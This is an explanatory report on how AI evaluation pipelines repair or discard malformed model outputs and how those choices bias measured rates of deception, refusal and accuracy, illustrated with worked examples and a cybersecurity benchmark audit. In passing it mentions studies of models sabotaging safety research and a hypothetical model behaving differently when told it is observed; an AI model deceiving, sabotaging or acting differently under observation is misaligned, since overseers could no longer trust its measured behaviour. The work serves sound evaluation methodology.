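# Silent repair of malformed model outputs and the validity of AI evaluations

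## What is a malformed output, and what do evaluation pipelines do with it?

In a language model evaluation, a program sends the model a set of prompts, reads an answer from each response, and computes a score from the answers, such as accuracy or the rate of harmful replies. The program runs the whole test and can read only the answer formats it was written to handle. The prompt therefore usually specifies a format, such as a single letter, a last line beginning with "ANSWER:", or JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields. Models usually comply. A *malformed output* is a response from which the program cannot read an answer in the required format.

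The program can then ask the model again, correct the text, leave the item out, or mark it as a failure. A *repair* is any step that turns a malformed output into a usable data point or removes it. Each repair can change which responses the published number is calculated from, but repairs look like routine technical details, and papers that describe them often do so in an appendix.

### From prompt to score

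Evaluation pipelines have much the same stages everywhere. *Concepts & Architecture*, part of the manual for the open-source benchmarking program lm-evaluation-harness, describes how each test item becomes a prompt, the model returns a raw response, and optional filters extract an answer. A scorer then grades the answer, and the program aggregates the grades over all items. Where no simple pattern can capture the answer, a *judge*, a language model that grades another model's responses, reads the response instead. If the result is a rate, the last step is to divide the number of responses that show the behaviour by the number of responses counted. An item can drop out at the filter, before this division, and the final percentage does not show that it was dropped.

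Alignment evaluations measure how often a model deceives, refuses, complies with a harmful request or states a given value. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether models would sabotage safety research and scored them by how often a judge flagged their runs. People then checked a subset of the flagged runs by hand and found that every run they reviewed was a false alarm, so the raw rate depended on the judge as well as on the models.

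Forced choice removes much of that uncertainty. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether social pressure changes models' factual and moral judgements, and wrote every question as a choice between A and B. They collected 972,000 responses from nine models under pressure. That is too many to read by hand, and a program can easily count changed answers only if both answers are letters. The dilemmas in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) come with the instruction "Answer with exactly 'Action 1' or 'Action 2' and nothing else". A second test in the same paper records the probability that the model assigns to each answer letter, so no text has to be read at all.

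A fixed format makes evaluation faster and results easier to compare, but it assumes that everything the model might do fits the format. A multiple-choice question, for example, has no letter for refusing to choose, which is one of the behaviours alignment researchers care about most.

### How an answer becomes unreadable

The most obvious kind of malformed output has broken syntax, such as a missing bracket or comma, which makes the JSON parser reject the whole reply. Most current models rarely make this error, but a few make it much more often. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), 19 of 21 models produced invalid JSON on fewer than 2% of text records, while GPT-OSS 20B did so on 13.2%.

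An output can be malformed even if its syntax is valid. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) sorted 1,126 failures from 3,997 attempts by nine models. In the most common failure, a cosmetic one, the model wrapped its JSON in a Markdown fence (three backticks that mark a block of code), and a strict parser rejected it. Only 48.0% of the 681 fenced outputs passed after the fence was removed, and most of the others also broke a length limit. Verma's categories also include a chatty sentence before the data, a copy of the blank form instead of a completed one, and values outside the permitted set. One model, asked for an identifier that had to start with a letter, returned "888_7th_avenue", which matches the street address but is invalid because it starts with a digit. The equivalent failures in forced-choice tasks are a missing answer line or a "C" when the only options are A and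 B.

Truncated replies stop at a length limit before the answer is complete. In *templar* (2026), a project on radiology report templates, 115 of 409 raw outputs failed strict parsing, most of them because of truncation. The parser's error messages did not reliably identify the cause. For example, when a model stopped one JSON object mid-string and began another, the parser reported an invalid control character.

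Empty replies are harder to interpret because very different events can produce them. In *Stochasticity Is Not the Hard Part* (2026), a study of how to order teaching material, four replies were empty because the model used up its allowance of tokens (the short pieces of text it generates one at a time) before it wrote any JSON. In one run of *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, safety guardrails caused all 47 of Claude Fable 5's failed responses. A refusal can also arrive as ordinary prose. Judges refuse too, and *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) traced some unreadable judge outputs to "overeager refusals". The same study found that judges sometimes returned valid JSON with empty fields, which parses without an error.

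Whether a reply counts as malformed depends on the parser as much as on the reply. In *EHR-Bench* (2026), a recruitment benchmark, the standard JSON parser decoded only 298 of 872 replies from MiniMax-M3, but a plain pattern search found exactly one verdict in each of the 872.

Infrastructure failures, such as lost connections, rate limits and timeouts, differ from malformed outputs because no response arrives, so there is no behaviour to misinterpret. Sending the request again is usually harmless, although a model that writes at great length will time out more often. Evaluators do not always separate infrastructure failures from malformed outputs. *Stochasticity Is Not the Hard Part* does, reporting seven invalid responses from the model and one run of unclear network status among 800. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a reliability benchmark, has separate categories for refusals and truncations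 but groups malformed responses with exhausted API quotas under "evaluation-harness error".

### One reply, seven treatments

In an invented test item, a dying man asks an assistant whether his estranged son ever called. The son did not. Option A is to say that he did, option B is to tell the truth, and the prompt ends with an instruction to answer with A or B only. The study reports the share of A answers as a deception rate. The model replies, "I would rather not choose, but A seems less harmful."

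A strict parser rejects this, and the evaluator has seven ways to go on.

A *retry* samples a new response to the unchanged prompt. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026), which tests how well models assess bias in medical studies, automatically retries any response with invalid JSON or an answer code outside the permitted list.

A *re-prompt* repeats the request with something added, usually an error message or a stricter instruction. Verma's pipeline appends the validation error and gives the model up to three more attempts.

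A *patch* changes or reinterprets the text of the response until the pipeline can read an answer. Either code or a second model can do this. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses code to strip fences from its judge's output, extract the first JSON object and rename fields that don't match the requested names. *GutenOCR* (2026), a system for reading documents, first runs model outputs through a library that closes brackets and adds missing commas. LangChain, a library for building language-model applications, has offered a component that sends the malformed text to another model and returns a clean object.

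*Constrained decoding* blocks every token that would break the required format during generation. *Dropping* excludes the malformed output from both the numerator and the denominator. *Counting as failure* keeps the item in the denominator and gives it the failing score, as *The LALA Benchmark* did with its blanks. Counting as failure is not a repair, because it neither removes the item nor invents an answer for it.

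Evaluators also mix these treatments. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), which tests whether models can review formal mathematics, leaves unreadable answers out of precision and recall but keeps them in the denominator of accuracy.

Here is what each treatment could make of the dying man's question.

| Treatment | What happens | What enters the deception rate |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The same prompt goes out again; this time the model answers "B" | One honest answer |
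| Re-prompt | The program adds "Invalid. Reply with A or B only"; the model answers "A" | One deceptive answer |
| Patch by code | A pattern search finds the lone letter A | One deceptive answer |
| Patch by a second model | Another model reads the sentence and returns "A", or "no choice" if its instructions allow that | One deceptive answer, or a non-answer |
| Constrained decoding | The model can produce only A or B, so the sentence never exists | Whichever letter the model generates |
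| Drop | The program discards the item | Nothing; the denominator shrinks by one |
| Count as failure | The program keeps the item and gives it a zero | One response without deception |

The model's disposition is the same in every row, but the entry can be deceptive, honest or absent. Only a second reader with a "no choice" label preserves the stated reluctance, and even that label does not record the model's lean towards A.

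The pattern search found the intended letter here, but a careless version would also find an A in "A hard question, so B". The zero in the last row lowers the model's score on an accuracy benchmark, but it makes the model look better on a test that measures a misbehaviour rate, where a one marks the bad outcome.

A length limit can cut off a reply before the pipeline processes it. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) limited A-or-B answers to three tokens, partly to reduce invalid responses. With that limit, the reply above would end at about "I would rather", and no later repair could recover the preference for A.

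### What common tools do by default

Libraries for building products tend to ask the model again when its output is malformed. When the answer comes back through a tool call (a structured request that the model fills in), LangChain by default catches every validation error, sends it to the model with the words "Please fix your mistakes", and takes the next attempt. In the worked example in LangChain's *Structured output*, the model is asked to extract a rating from 1 to 5 from the review "Amazing product, 10/10!". The model returns 10, receives the error, and returns 5. The message history keeps both attempts, but the structured result holds only the 5, so a script that saves only the result loses the 10. If the model refuses to answer, LangChain with the same method ends the run without a structured answer unless the developer adds a component that raises an error.

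Pydantic AI, a competing library, allows one retry of the final answer by default. According to Pydantic's *Retries*, the library sends the model the error details with "Fix the errors and try again" and leaves that message in the history. This report calls this kind of retry a re-prompt. The manual treats network retries separately, and these leave nothing in the history.

That separation is easy to lose in other libraries. Instructor's *Retry Logic with Tenacity* warns users that the same setting name, `max_retries`, controls repeated network requests in one place and repeated extraction attempts in another. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* lists timeouts, rate limits and "an incorrect structure" together as errors that trigger automatic retries.

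Tools built for evaluation handle malformed outputs differently. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, includes a scorer that searches a response for a set pattern. UK AISI's *Scorers* specifies that a response without the pattern is graded "incorrect", with the reason "invalid_response_format", and that an empty reply gets the same grade with the reason "no_response". Both count as zero in the default metrics, and a separate scoring policy covers how errors and missing scores affect a result. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* says that when the judge's output is unreadable, Inspect's built-in model grader records the item as unscored and the metrics exclude it. Inspect therefore counts the tested model's malformed outputs as failures but excludes items with malformed judge outputs, and both choices are defensible.

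The harness described earlier stores raw responses before it filters them. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Filters*, a user can run a strict and a lenient extraction over the same responses and get a separate row of results for each.

### When a repair is silent

A *silent repair* is one that a reader cannot see in the reported results. Logging a repair does not make it visible there. LangChain's example keeps a record of the rejected rating of 10, but a paper that reported only the average rating would still have repaired it silently. *BenSyc* (2026), a benchmark of flattery and agreement in Bengali conversations, retried malformed JSON, and failures were logged "rather than silently discarded". Such a log allows the failures to be counted later but is not itself a count.

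A repair can also be visible. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* drops outputs it cannot parse, but it reports the number of parsed trials for each model, such as 626 for GPT 5.1 and 554 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Stochasticity Is Not the Hard Part* has a "no-repair policy" that excludes invalid runs from the performance summaries. Under the definition used here, that exclusion is a drop and therefore a repair, but it is visible because the study reports how many runs were invalid.

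Repair makes sense in product libraries. An application that books a meeting needs a date, and a reply without a readable one is worth nothing to its user. OpenAI advertises its version of constrained decoding in *Structured Outputs* with "No need to validate or retry incorrectly formatted responses", but the same guide concedes that refusals and token limits can still break the format. According to Verma, engineers still keep their repair loops because support for format rules varies between providers and because some checks, such as whether two fields agree, cannot be enforced during generation.

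A researcher studying how models respond to an impossible scale needs the 10, but if the evaluation is built on a product library, the library's defaults discard it. Even advice for evaluators can lead them to discard such outputs. A guide from LangChain shows how to avoid logging runs that end in an error, re-run only those examples and add the new results to the same experiment. The guide is meant for rate limits and network faults. But if a parser raises an error whenever a model declines to answer, this procedure also drops the refusals and re-runs those examples, so the finished experiment contains only the attempts in which the model answered.

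## How does repairing outputs change what a score measures?

When a program retries every malformed reply until it gets a valid one, its score measures only what the model does when it keeps to the format. The score appears to cover everything the model did because every prompt ends up with an answer. How much the discarded replies matter depends on how often the model breaks the format and how differently it behaves when it does.

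### The error on a single prompt

Suppose an evaluator sends the same prompt to a model a great many times. The *validity rate*, *v*, is the share of first attempts from which the program can read an answer. Let *a* be the share of readable responses that show the behaviour under test, such as deception, and *b* the share of malformed responses that show it. The true first-attempt rate of misbehaviour is

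*va* + (1 − *v*)*b*.

Retrying until an answer is readable gives a different number. The first attempt produces a readable, misbehaving answer with probability *va*. With probability 1 − *v* it produces something malformed and the program samples again, so the second attempt adds (1 − *v*)*va*, the third adds (1 − *v*)²*va*, and so on. The series sums to *a*, and *b* has dropped out entirely. Subtracting the true rate from the reported rate leaves the error:

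*a* − [*va* + (1 − *v*)*b*] = (1 − *v*)(*a* − *b*).

This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because the cases an evaluator keeps differ from those that are lost. Dropping malformed outputs (the *drop rule*) produces exactly the same error on a single prompt, because a share *a* of the remaining responses misbehave.

The derivation assumes that every retry is a fresh random draw. If the model always picks its most probable token, each retry should return the same malformed reply until the program gives up, so retrying has the same effect as dropping the reply.

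The error is a product, so it is zero only when one of its factors is zero. If *v* = 1, there is nothing to repair. If *a* = *b*, malformed responses show misbehavior as often as readable ones, so losing them doesn't change the score. Since *a* and *b* both lie between 0 and 1, they differ by at most 1, so the error cannot exceed 1 − *v* in either direction. It reaches that limit only if every readable response shows misbehavior and no malformed one does, or the reverse.

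That ceiling is much less reassuring when the measured rate is low than when it is high, and rates of serious misbehaviour are often low. Suppose 2% of a model's responses are malformed, and it misbehaves in 0.5% of the readable responses and a quarter of the malformed ones. The true rate is then 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 25%, or about 1.0%, so leaving out the malformed responses misses half of the misbehaviour.

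Survey researchers have long used the same formula to describe nonresponse bias. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019), which describes surveys run inside a software product, defines the bias as the population mean minus the respondent mean, so its sign is the reverse of the one used here. It also concludes that results are more vulnerable when respondents and nonrespondents differ more or when fewer people respond. However, *A Comparison of Strategies for Recruiting Teachers Into Survey Panels* cites a meta-analysis by Groves and Peytcheva which found that nonresponse rates predict nonresponse bias poorly. This can happen because the bias stays small when *a* − *b* is small, even if 1 − *v* is large.

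Among people, respondents and nonrespondents can differ greatly. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) describes a Belgian health survey with a 61.4% response rate whose estimate of poor health was 19% lower than the national census's, which had a 96.5% response rate. Presumably some people in poor health were less inclined to answer questions about it. A model has no such reason to avoid a questionnaire, but safety training can make it tend to decline certain questions, and the answer format often has no option for a refusal.

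Collecting more responses does not help. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) reviews an identity published by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng in 2018, which writes the error of a sample mean as

ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ.

Here ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and having the outcome, *f* is the share of the population that the sample includes, and σ is the spread of the outcome. If *f* is the validity rate *v* and the outcome is misbehaviour on one prompt, the expression reduces to (1 − *v*)(*a* − *b*). The result does not depend on the number of responses, so, as Meng warned, more data only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value.

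### Why dropping and retrying disagree

The drop rule and retrying until valid make the same error on a single prompt but different errors across the many prompts in a real evaluation, where some prompts produce far more malformed output than others. The drop rule weights each prompt in proportion to its *v*, because a prompt that loses 40% of its responses contributes 40% fewer to the average. Retrying replaces each malformed response with a valid one, so all prompts count equally.

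In a hypothetical evaluation, a model receives 10,000 prompts, once each. Half are ordinary requests, on which 98% of its answers are well-formed (*v* = 0.98) and 2% misbehave, whether or not the answer is well-formed (*a* = *b* = 0.02). The other half are dilemmas, on which only 60% of its answers are well-formed (*v* = 0.60). Of those, 30% misbehave (*a* = 0.30), compared with 5% of the malformed answers (*b* = 0.05), most of which are refusals in prose.

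On average, the 5,000 ordinary prompts produce 4,900 readable responses, of which 98 show misbehavior, and 100 malformed ones, of which 2 do. The 5,000 dilemmas produce 3,000 readable responses, of which 900 show misbehavior, and 2,000 malformed ones, of which 100 do. The true first-attempt misbehavior rate is therefore 1,100 in 10,000.

| Treatment of malformed outputs | Counted as misbehaving | Denominator | Reported rate |
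|---|---|---|---|
| None needed: a reader classifies every first attempt | 1,100 | 10,000 | 11.0% (the truth) |
| Drop | 998 | 7,900 | 12.6% |
| Up to two attempts, then drop | 1,360 | 9,198 | 14.8% |
| Up to three attempts, then drop | 1,504 | 9,680 | 15.5% |
| Retry until valid | 1,600 | 10,000 | 16.0% |
| Count as safe | 998 | 10,000 | 10.0% |
| Count as misbehaviour | 3,098 | 10,000 | 31.0% |

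The same model on the same prompts can score anywhere from 10.0% to 31.0%. A paper that reported only "the model misbehaved in 16% of cases" would overstate the true rate by nearly half, and a reader could not detect the error.

The capped rows fall between dropping and retrying because a limit of *k* attempts gives each prompt a weight of 1 − (1 − *v*)^*k*. For the dilemmas, that weight is 0.60 after one attempt, 0.84 after two and 0.936 after three. In this example, allowing a second attempt moves the result by more than two percentage points. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a study of how models update probabilities, uses a cap of two attempts. It samples the same prompt once more when parsing fails and records the item as missing if the second attempt also fails.

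Dropping comes closer to the truth than retrying here only because its two errors happen to partly cancel. It uses an inflated rate for the dilemmas but gives them too little weight. In general, the dropped score minus the retried score equals the covariance between *v* and *a* across prompts, divided by the average *v*. In the example this is −0.0266 / 0.79, or about −3.4 points. The two scores agree only if the prompts that produce malformed output are as prone to misbehaviour as the rest.

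Suppose the malformed replies to the dilemmas are mostly long justifications for doing the wrong thing, so that *b* is 0.60 instead of 0.05, and nothing else changes. Then 1,200 of the 2,000 malformed responses show misbehaviour, and the true rate doubles from 11.0% to 22.0%. Retrying still gives 16.0%, and the other repaired scores in the table stay the same too, since none of them depends on *b*. Retrying overstated misbehaviour by 5 points before and understates it by 6 here, and we can't tell from the readable data which case applies. The ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for this error either. For the drop rule, with 7,900 readable answers, it runs from about 11.9% to 13.4%, which excludes both true rates.

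The last two rows of the table are valid in both cases because they give the lowest and highest true rates consistent with the readable answers. These bounds are 21 points apart.

An average validity rate can hide all of this. Across the whole example, 79% of first attempts are readable, but nearly all the losses come from the dilemmas. Official statistics face a similar problem with questions that many respondents skip. *Statistical Standards*, from the US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), requires a bias analysis for each item with high nonresponse. The equivalent in a model evaluation is a validity rate for each prompt or type of prompt.

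### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by the reason it is missing. The classification goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976), which examined when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the gaps. The standard labels are now *missing completely at random*, *missing at random* and *missing not at random*. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) points out that Rubin's paper did not use the first label and that later authors have used the second inconsistently.

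*Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) illustrates the classification with a school survey that records pupils' age, gender and obesity. If some pupils accidentally lose their questionnaires, the data are missing completely at random. If teenagers of a certain age rebel and refuse to give their weight, the data are missing at random, because the gaps depend on age, which the school has on record. If obese pupils withhold their weight out of embarrassment, the data are missing not at random, because the gaps depend on the missing values themselves.

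Data are **missing completely at random** when, according to the textbook chapter *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, "the probability of being missing is the same for all cases". For example, a disk fault might destroy every tenth response in an evaluation. Then *v* is the same for all prompts and *a* = *b*, so dropping and retrying both give the right answer on average. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) had language models fill in a questionnaire on learning habits as simulated respondents. Some models stopped partway through a batch of respondents and generated nothing for the rest. The paper treats this loss as equivalent to missing completely at random, because an item's position had no connection with the answers. That argument is reasonable for a cut-off that depends on position. It would be weaker for a token limit on individual replies, because a model that hedges or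 argues with the question writes longer replies than one that just picks a letter.

The name **missing at random** is misleading, as Mohan and Pearl acknowledge, because the gaps are random only after the analyst accounts for something recorded for every case, which in an evaluation is usually the prompt. Suppose dilemmas still produce 40% malformed output, but only because their length makes the model less likely to follow the answer format, so misbehavior is equally common in readable and malformed replies to the same prompt. With *b* for the dilemmas set to 0.30, the true rate in the worked example becomes 16.0%. Retrying malformed replies now gives the correct rate, while dropping them gives 12.6%.

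Mohan and Pearl show how to recover the right answer in such cases without collecting new data. In their school survey, the analyst estimates the distribution of obesity within each age group from the pupils who answered, then weights the groups by their true shares. An evaluator can likewise compute the misbehaviour rate among the readable responses to each type of prompt, then weight each rate by that type's share of the prompt set. With two equally common types and rates of 2% and 30%, the overall rate is 16%. This correction requires no retries, only a record of which prompt each response belonged to and some readable responses of every type.

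Answers are **missing not at random** when the chance of an answer being readable depends on the answer itself, even among responses to the same prompt. This happens when a model replies with a letter if it is willing to choose and with a paragraph if it is not. It also happens in both versions of the worked example in which *a* and *b* differ on the dilemmas. Neither retrying nor reweighting helps, because both assume that the unreadable responses to a prompt resemble the readable ones.

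Safety refusals are easy to put in the wrong category of missing data. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, tested a scoring method on simulated benchmark data with all three kinds of gaps. They listed safety refusals as missing "completely at random", along with network delays and exceeded rate limits, reasoning that such failures are external. Later they simulated data missing not at random by hiding the wrong answers to certain questions, citing questions that trigger a model's safety mechanisms as one motivation. Unlike a rate limit, a safety refusal is a reaction to the question. If an evaluation measures willingness to cause harm, a refusal is the outcome, and treating it as random loss leaves out the behavior being measured.

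Statistical adjustment can hide how much a result depends on the treatment of missing cases. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models know their own limits, tested whether routing tasks to outside help reduces failures in a model's weak areas. Many cases were missing, a large share of them because of failed API calls, and diagnostics suggested that they were not missing completely at random. With missing cases dropped, the intervention reduced failures by 72.9%. Reweighting the remaining cases by their estimated chance of being observed also gave 72.9%. Counting missing cases as failures gave 55.5%, and allowing for data missing not at random gave a range of 12.3% to 77.8%. The agreement between the first two figures is weak evidence that the missing cases were harmless. Reweighting corrects only for recorded features such as the model and the domain, so it would leave the estimate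 unchanged even if the missing cases had failed far more often than similar observed cases.

Evaluators can check whether data are missing at random more easily than survey statisticians can. A pupil who withholds their weight from a survey leaves a blank, but a malformed output usually leaves text that evaluators can read, provided the pipeline saved the text before repairing it.

### Comparing models and conditions

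The bias can distort comparisons between models because it is seldom the same for each one, as models differ widely in *v*. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked twelve models for yes-or-no judgements on code, comments and meals. The parser could not read 0.05% of replies from DeepSeek V4 Flash, 22.3% from Claude Opus 4.6 and 28.4% from Qwen3 30B. The last two often gave conditional answers, such as "This depends on", instead of the yes or no that the parser needed.

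Suppose two models both misbehave in 10% of their readable responses and 60% of their malformed ones. Model X keeps to the format 98% of the time and model Y 70% of the time. If malformed responses are retried, both models score 10%, but their true misbehavior rates are 11% for X and 25% for Y. If Y instead misbehaves in 9% of its readable responses, the published ranking lists Y as the safer model, although its true rate is still more than twice X's. If both models misbehave in 10% of readable responses but their malformed responses are all harmless refusals, they still tie at 10%, although the true rates are 9.8% for X and 7.0% for Y because Y refuses more often.

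The ranking of models depends on an assumption whichever denominator is used. *Enhancing LLM Evaluations* (Bradley, 2025), which tests reading comprehension on deliberately garbled text, defines accuracy both as correct answers divided by valid answers and as correct answers divided by questions asked. The second equals the first multiplied by *v*, the fraction of questions that receive a valid answer. Two models whose valid answers are equally accurate therefore tie under the first definition but are ranked by format compliance under the second.

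Experiments that compare conditions have the same problem whenever the treatment affects *v*. The error in the measured effect is the treated condition's error minus the control condition's, so the errors cancel only if they are equal.

A treatment can change the measured rate of misbehaviour by changing only the format of the responses. For example, a model might give 100 responses to a dilemma. Of the 60 that the program can read, 18 show misbehaviour, and of the 40 that are malformed, 2 do. The true rate is 20%, but the rate measured with retries is 30%. A clearer instruction then leads the model to put 20 of the malformed responses, including one that shows misbehaviour, into the required format without changing what they express. The program can now read 80 responses, of which 19 show misbehaviour, so the rate measured with retries is 23.8%. The new prompt appears to reduce misbehaviour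 by about six points, although the true rate is still 20%.

A treatment can also change the behaviour without changing the reported score. Suppose a researcher adds a sign that the model is being observed, to test whether it behaves better under supervision. The values of *a* and *b* stay at 0.30 and 0.05, but the sign makes the model follow the format more often, and *v* rises from 0.60 to 0.90. The model now gives fewer refusals in prose and more committed answers, so the true rate rises from 20% to 27.5%. The score with retrying is 30% with and without the sign, so the researcher concludes that observation has no effect.

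Such a distortion is possible in Temkit's study, which measured whether a history of mostly "no" or mostly "yes" verdicts sways the next one. The parser failed on 9.71% of replies without any history, 6.29% after a mostly negative history and 7.38% after a mostly positive one, and these differences were statistically significant. If the gap between readable and malformed replies were the same in every condition, the 3.4-point difference between no history and a negative history could distort the measured effect by at most 3.4 points. The study's average effect is about five points, so this distortion could account for much of it, but not all. The distortion could be larger if the gap also varies between conditions.

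Fine-tuning changes *v* because one of the things it teaches is how to follow format instructions. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) gave language models the same rating task as human survey respondents and found significantly more invalid responses from base models, which have learned only to continue text, than from instruction-tuned models. A few of the tuned models' invalid answers were refusals, for example to make a hiring decision. Both *v* and the content of the malformed replies may therefore differ between the two kinds of model, and a before-and-after comparison that drops invalid answers uses two sets of responses selected in different ways.

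### When the readable rate is the right target

The analysis so far treats the first-attempt rate as the true score, but an evaluator may be interested in *a* instead. Many products retry malformed output automatically, so their users see only readable answers, and an evaluation that retries in the same way measures what those users get. This justifies using *a* only if the evaluation and the product share the same format, parser and retry rule. The retry rule matters because a library that sends the model an error message samples from a different distribution than one that resends the original prompt.

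The cap on attempts also matters. A product that allows three attempts on the dilemmas delivers a readable answer to 93.6% of requests, and the model misbehaves in 30% of those answers, so 28.1% of all requests end in misbehavior. Without retries, the figure would be 18%. The retry loop raises it by asking again whenever the model declines. Someone deciding whether to deploy the product needs to know this, and an evaluation that reports only *a* attributes to the model alone a result that the model and the retry loop produce together.

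In *Generalist Vision-Language Models for Fast Radio Burst detection*, Santos, Queiroz and colleagues (2026) measured small models' first decisions when asked to recognise brief radio signals from space in images of telescope data. Their program repeated calls that failed for technical reasons, such as timeouts, but never resampled malformed JSON. They argue that calling a model until it returns valid output would also measure "a response-selection strategy". The rule made no difference in their main test, where all 2,000 responses were valid.

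The case for *a* is weaker for most alignment evaluations than it is for products. The fixed format is for the evaluator's convenience, and a person who brings the same dilemma to a chatbot doesn't impose one. That person reads the hesitant paragraph that the parser would have discarded. If a paper makes a claim about how often a model deceives people, the rate should include responses that a person could read but the parser could not.

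For some outputs, even the first-attempt rate is unclear. The formula assumes that each malformed response either shows the behaviour or does not, but for a reply cut off after three tokens, *b* can only refer to how the reply would have continued. A stated refusal to choose is a real response, but it may fit neither label. In these cases it is better to estimate three shares, for responses that show the behaviour, responses that do not, and responses that cannot be classified. Accuracy benchmarks often avoid the problem by making valid JSON part of the task. A malformed output then counts as a failure, so *b* (now the share of malformed outputs that are correct) is zero and the score over all questions asked is exact. This does not work for a deception rate, because setting *b* to zero would count every malformed output as honest.

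## How far do scores move when unreadable answers are dropped or recovered?

Most measurements of this effect come from capability tests, where each question has a known right answer, so an evaluator can score the same stored responses under several rules and compare the results. None of the studies in this section measured deception, refusal or any other misbehaviour. In alignment evaluations too, changing the parser or the denominator, or using a second model, can move a score a long way while the tested model's responses stay the same. But the sizes of the shifts in these studies do not apply to alignment evaluations, because they depend on how often a particular model breaks a particular format.

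### An audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks

The most thorough measurements come from cybersecurity. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight benchmarks of security knowledge and analysis, with 48,662 questions in 23 tasks. They tested ten models: two commercial ones (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), four general models with public weights, and four specialised for security work. For each benchmark, they reconstructed the original scoring procedure and saved every raw response with its prompt and settings. The reconstruction involved some guesswork because, of the 72 settings they checked (nine per benchmark), 44 were either missing from the documentation or inconsistent with the released code.

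The saved responses allowed two kinds of comparison. *Re-scoring* applies a different parser or denominator to the same responses, so any change in the score comes from that parser or denominator. *Re-generation* changes the prompt, the length limit or some other setting and runs the model again, so the responses change too.

The largest change from re-scoring comes from CTI-Bench, a threat intelligence benchmark. In one of its tasks, the model reads a description of a software vulnerability and gives the standard identifier for the underlying type of weakness, such as CWE-79, on the last line. Gemma-4, an open-weight model from Google, gave a readable identifier in 2 of 1,000 responses, and both were correct. CTI-Bench drops unreadable responses, so Gemma-4 scored 100.0%. Dividing by all 1,000 questions instead gives 0.2% and moves Gemma-4 from first place among the ten models to last.

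Neither number is a good estimate of how well Gemma-4 can identify software weaknesses. No identifier appeared in 945 of its responses. One example in the audit repeats the number 262594 over and over, and another response is blank. When Berriche and colleagues ran the task again with a standardised setup, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%. The new run changed several settings at once, so it can't show which of them caused the problem.

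The two denominators often give different scores for the weaker models. Five tasks in CTI-Bench and SECURE, another of the eight benchmarks, give 50 combinations of model and task. In 19 of them, the two scores are more than five points apart, and the median gap among those 19 is 41.4 points. The 19 include all five tasks for both Gemma-4 and Foundation-Sec, a small security model, but none for either commercial model.

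The table compares five of the 19 with the scores from the fresh runs.

| Model and task | Unreadable answers dropped | Unreadable answers counted as wrong | Fresh run, standardised setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4, naming the weakness (CTI-Bench) | 100.0% | 0.2% | 70.9% |
| Primus-Nemotron, questions on weaknesses (SECURE) | 100.0% | 9.4% | 94.1% |
| Foundation-Sec, true or false (SECURE) | 77.8% | 1.5% | 81.1% |
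| Llama-3.3, multiple choice (CTI-Bench) | 66.1% | 24.7% | 65.6% |
| Primus-Merged, multiple choice (CTI-Bench) | 17.6% | 0.2% | 45.0% |

In all 19 combinations, dropping the unreadable answers gave a score closer to the fresh score than counting them as wrong did. The score was within seven points of the fresh one in 12 combinations and more than 20 points off, usually too low, in the other seven. The comparison is loose because the fresh runs also used a different answer reader, but it suggests that on these tests the readable answers were often a fair sample of what the model could do.

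That finding is least likely to hold in an alignment evaluation. A model that keeps printing 262594 until it reaches its length limit may still be able to answer correctly, and a better setup can elicit that answer. But when a model declines to answer a moral dilemma, it has already shown the behaviour being tested, so a setup that gets it to choose a lettered option changes the result.

### A median fall of 55.9 points

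AthenaBench, also in the audit, asks models to rate how severe a vulnerability is. The answer is a string of codes that converts to a severity between 0 and 10. If *d* is the average distance between the predicted and the correct severity, the score is

100 × max(0, 1 − *d*/7.7).

AthenaBench leaves out strings that its parser cannot read, and this affects nine of the ten models. Berriche and colleagues re-scored the same responses, giving each unreadable one an error of 10, the largest possible. The scores of the affected models fell by a median of 55.9 points. Gemma-4's score fell furthest, from 85.4% to 0.0%.

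These falls reflect the penalty as well as the number of unreadable answers. The score reaches zero at an average error of 7.7, so counting an unreadable answer as an error of 10 lowers the score more than giving it a zero would. If a model's readable answers are off by one severity point on average, its score falls by 55.9 points when just under half of its answers are unreadable and reaches zero when about three-quarters are. The 55.9 points are therefore the distance to a worst case, not an estimate of how wrong the published scores were. In the fresh run, which kept the same penalty, Gemma-4 scored 87.8%, slightly more than it had with its unreadable answers dropped.

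### Changes in the rankings

Berriche and colleagues also ran all ten models through a common pipeline, with the same prompt formatting, generation settings and answer reader wherever the benchmarks allowed it. Every model except GPT-5.4 moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. The correlation between the old and new rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, was 0.73 on CyberMetric, 0.03 on SecEval and −0.47 on MMLU-CS, a set of 100 computer security questions. On MMLU-CS, all four models specialized for security fell three to seven places, while Gemma-4 rose six.

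Not all of this can be attributed to unreadable answers. The common pipeline also generated new responses, and on five of the eight benchmarks the new responses changed the ranking of models more than the new way of reading them did. On AthenaBench, for example, rankings from the old and new responses correlated at only 0.34 under the same simple parser, while rankings from two ways of reading the new responses correlated at 0.99. Some of the changed settings, such as length limits, affect how many answers are readable, but the audit does not separate that effect from the rest.

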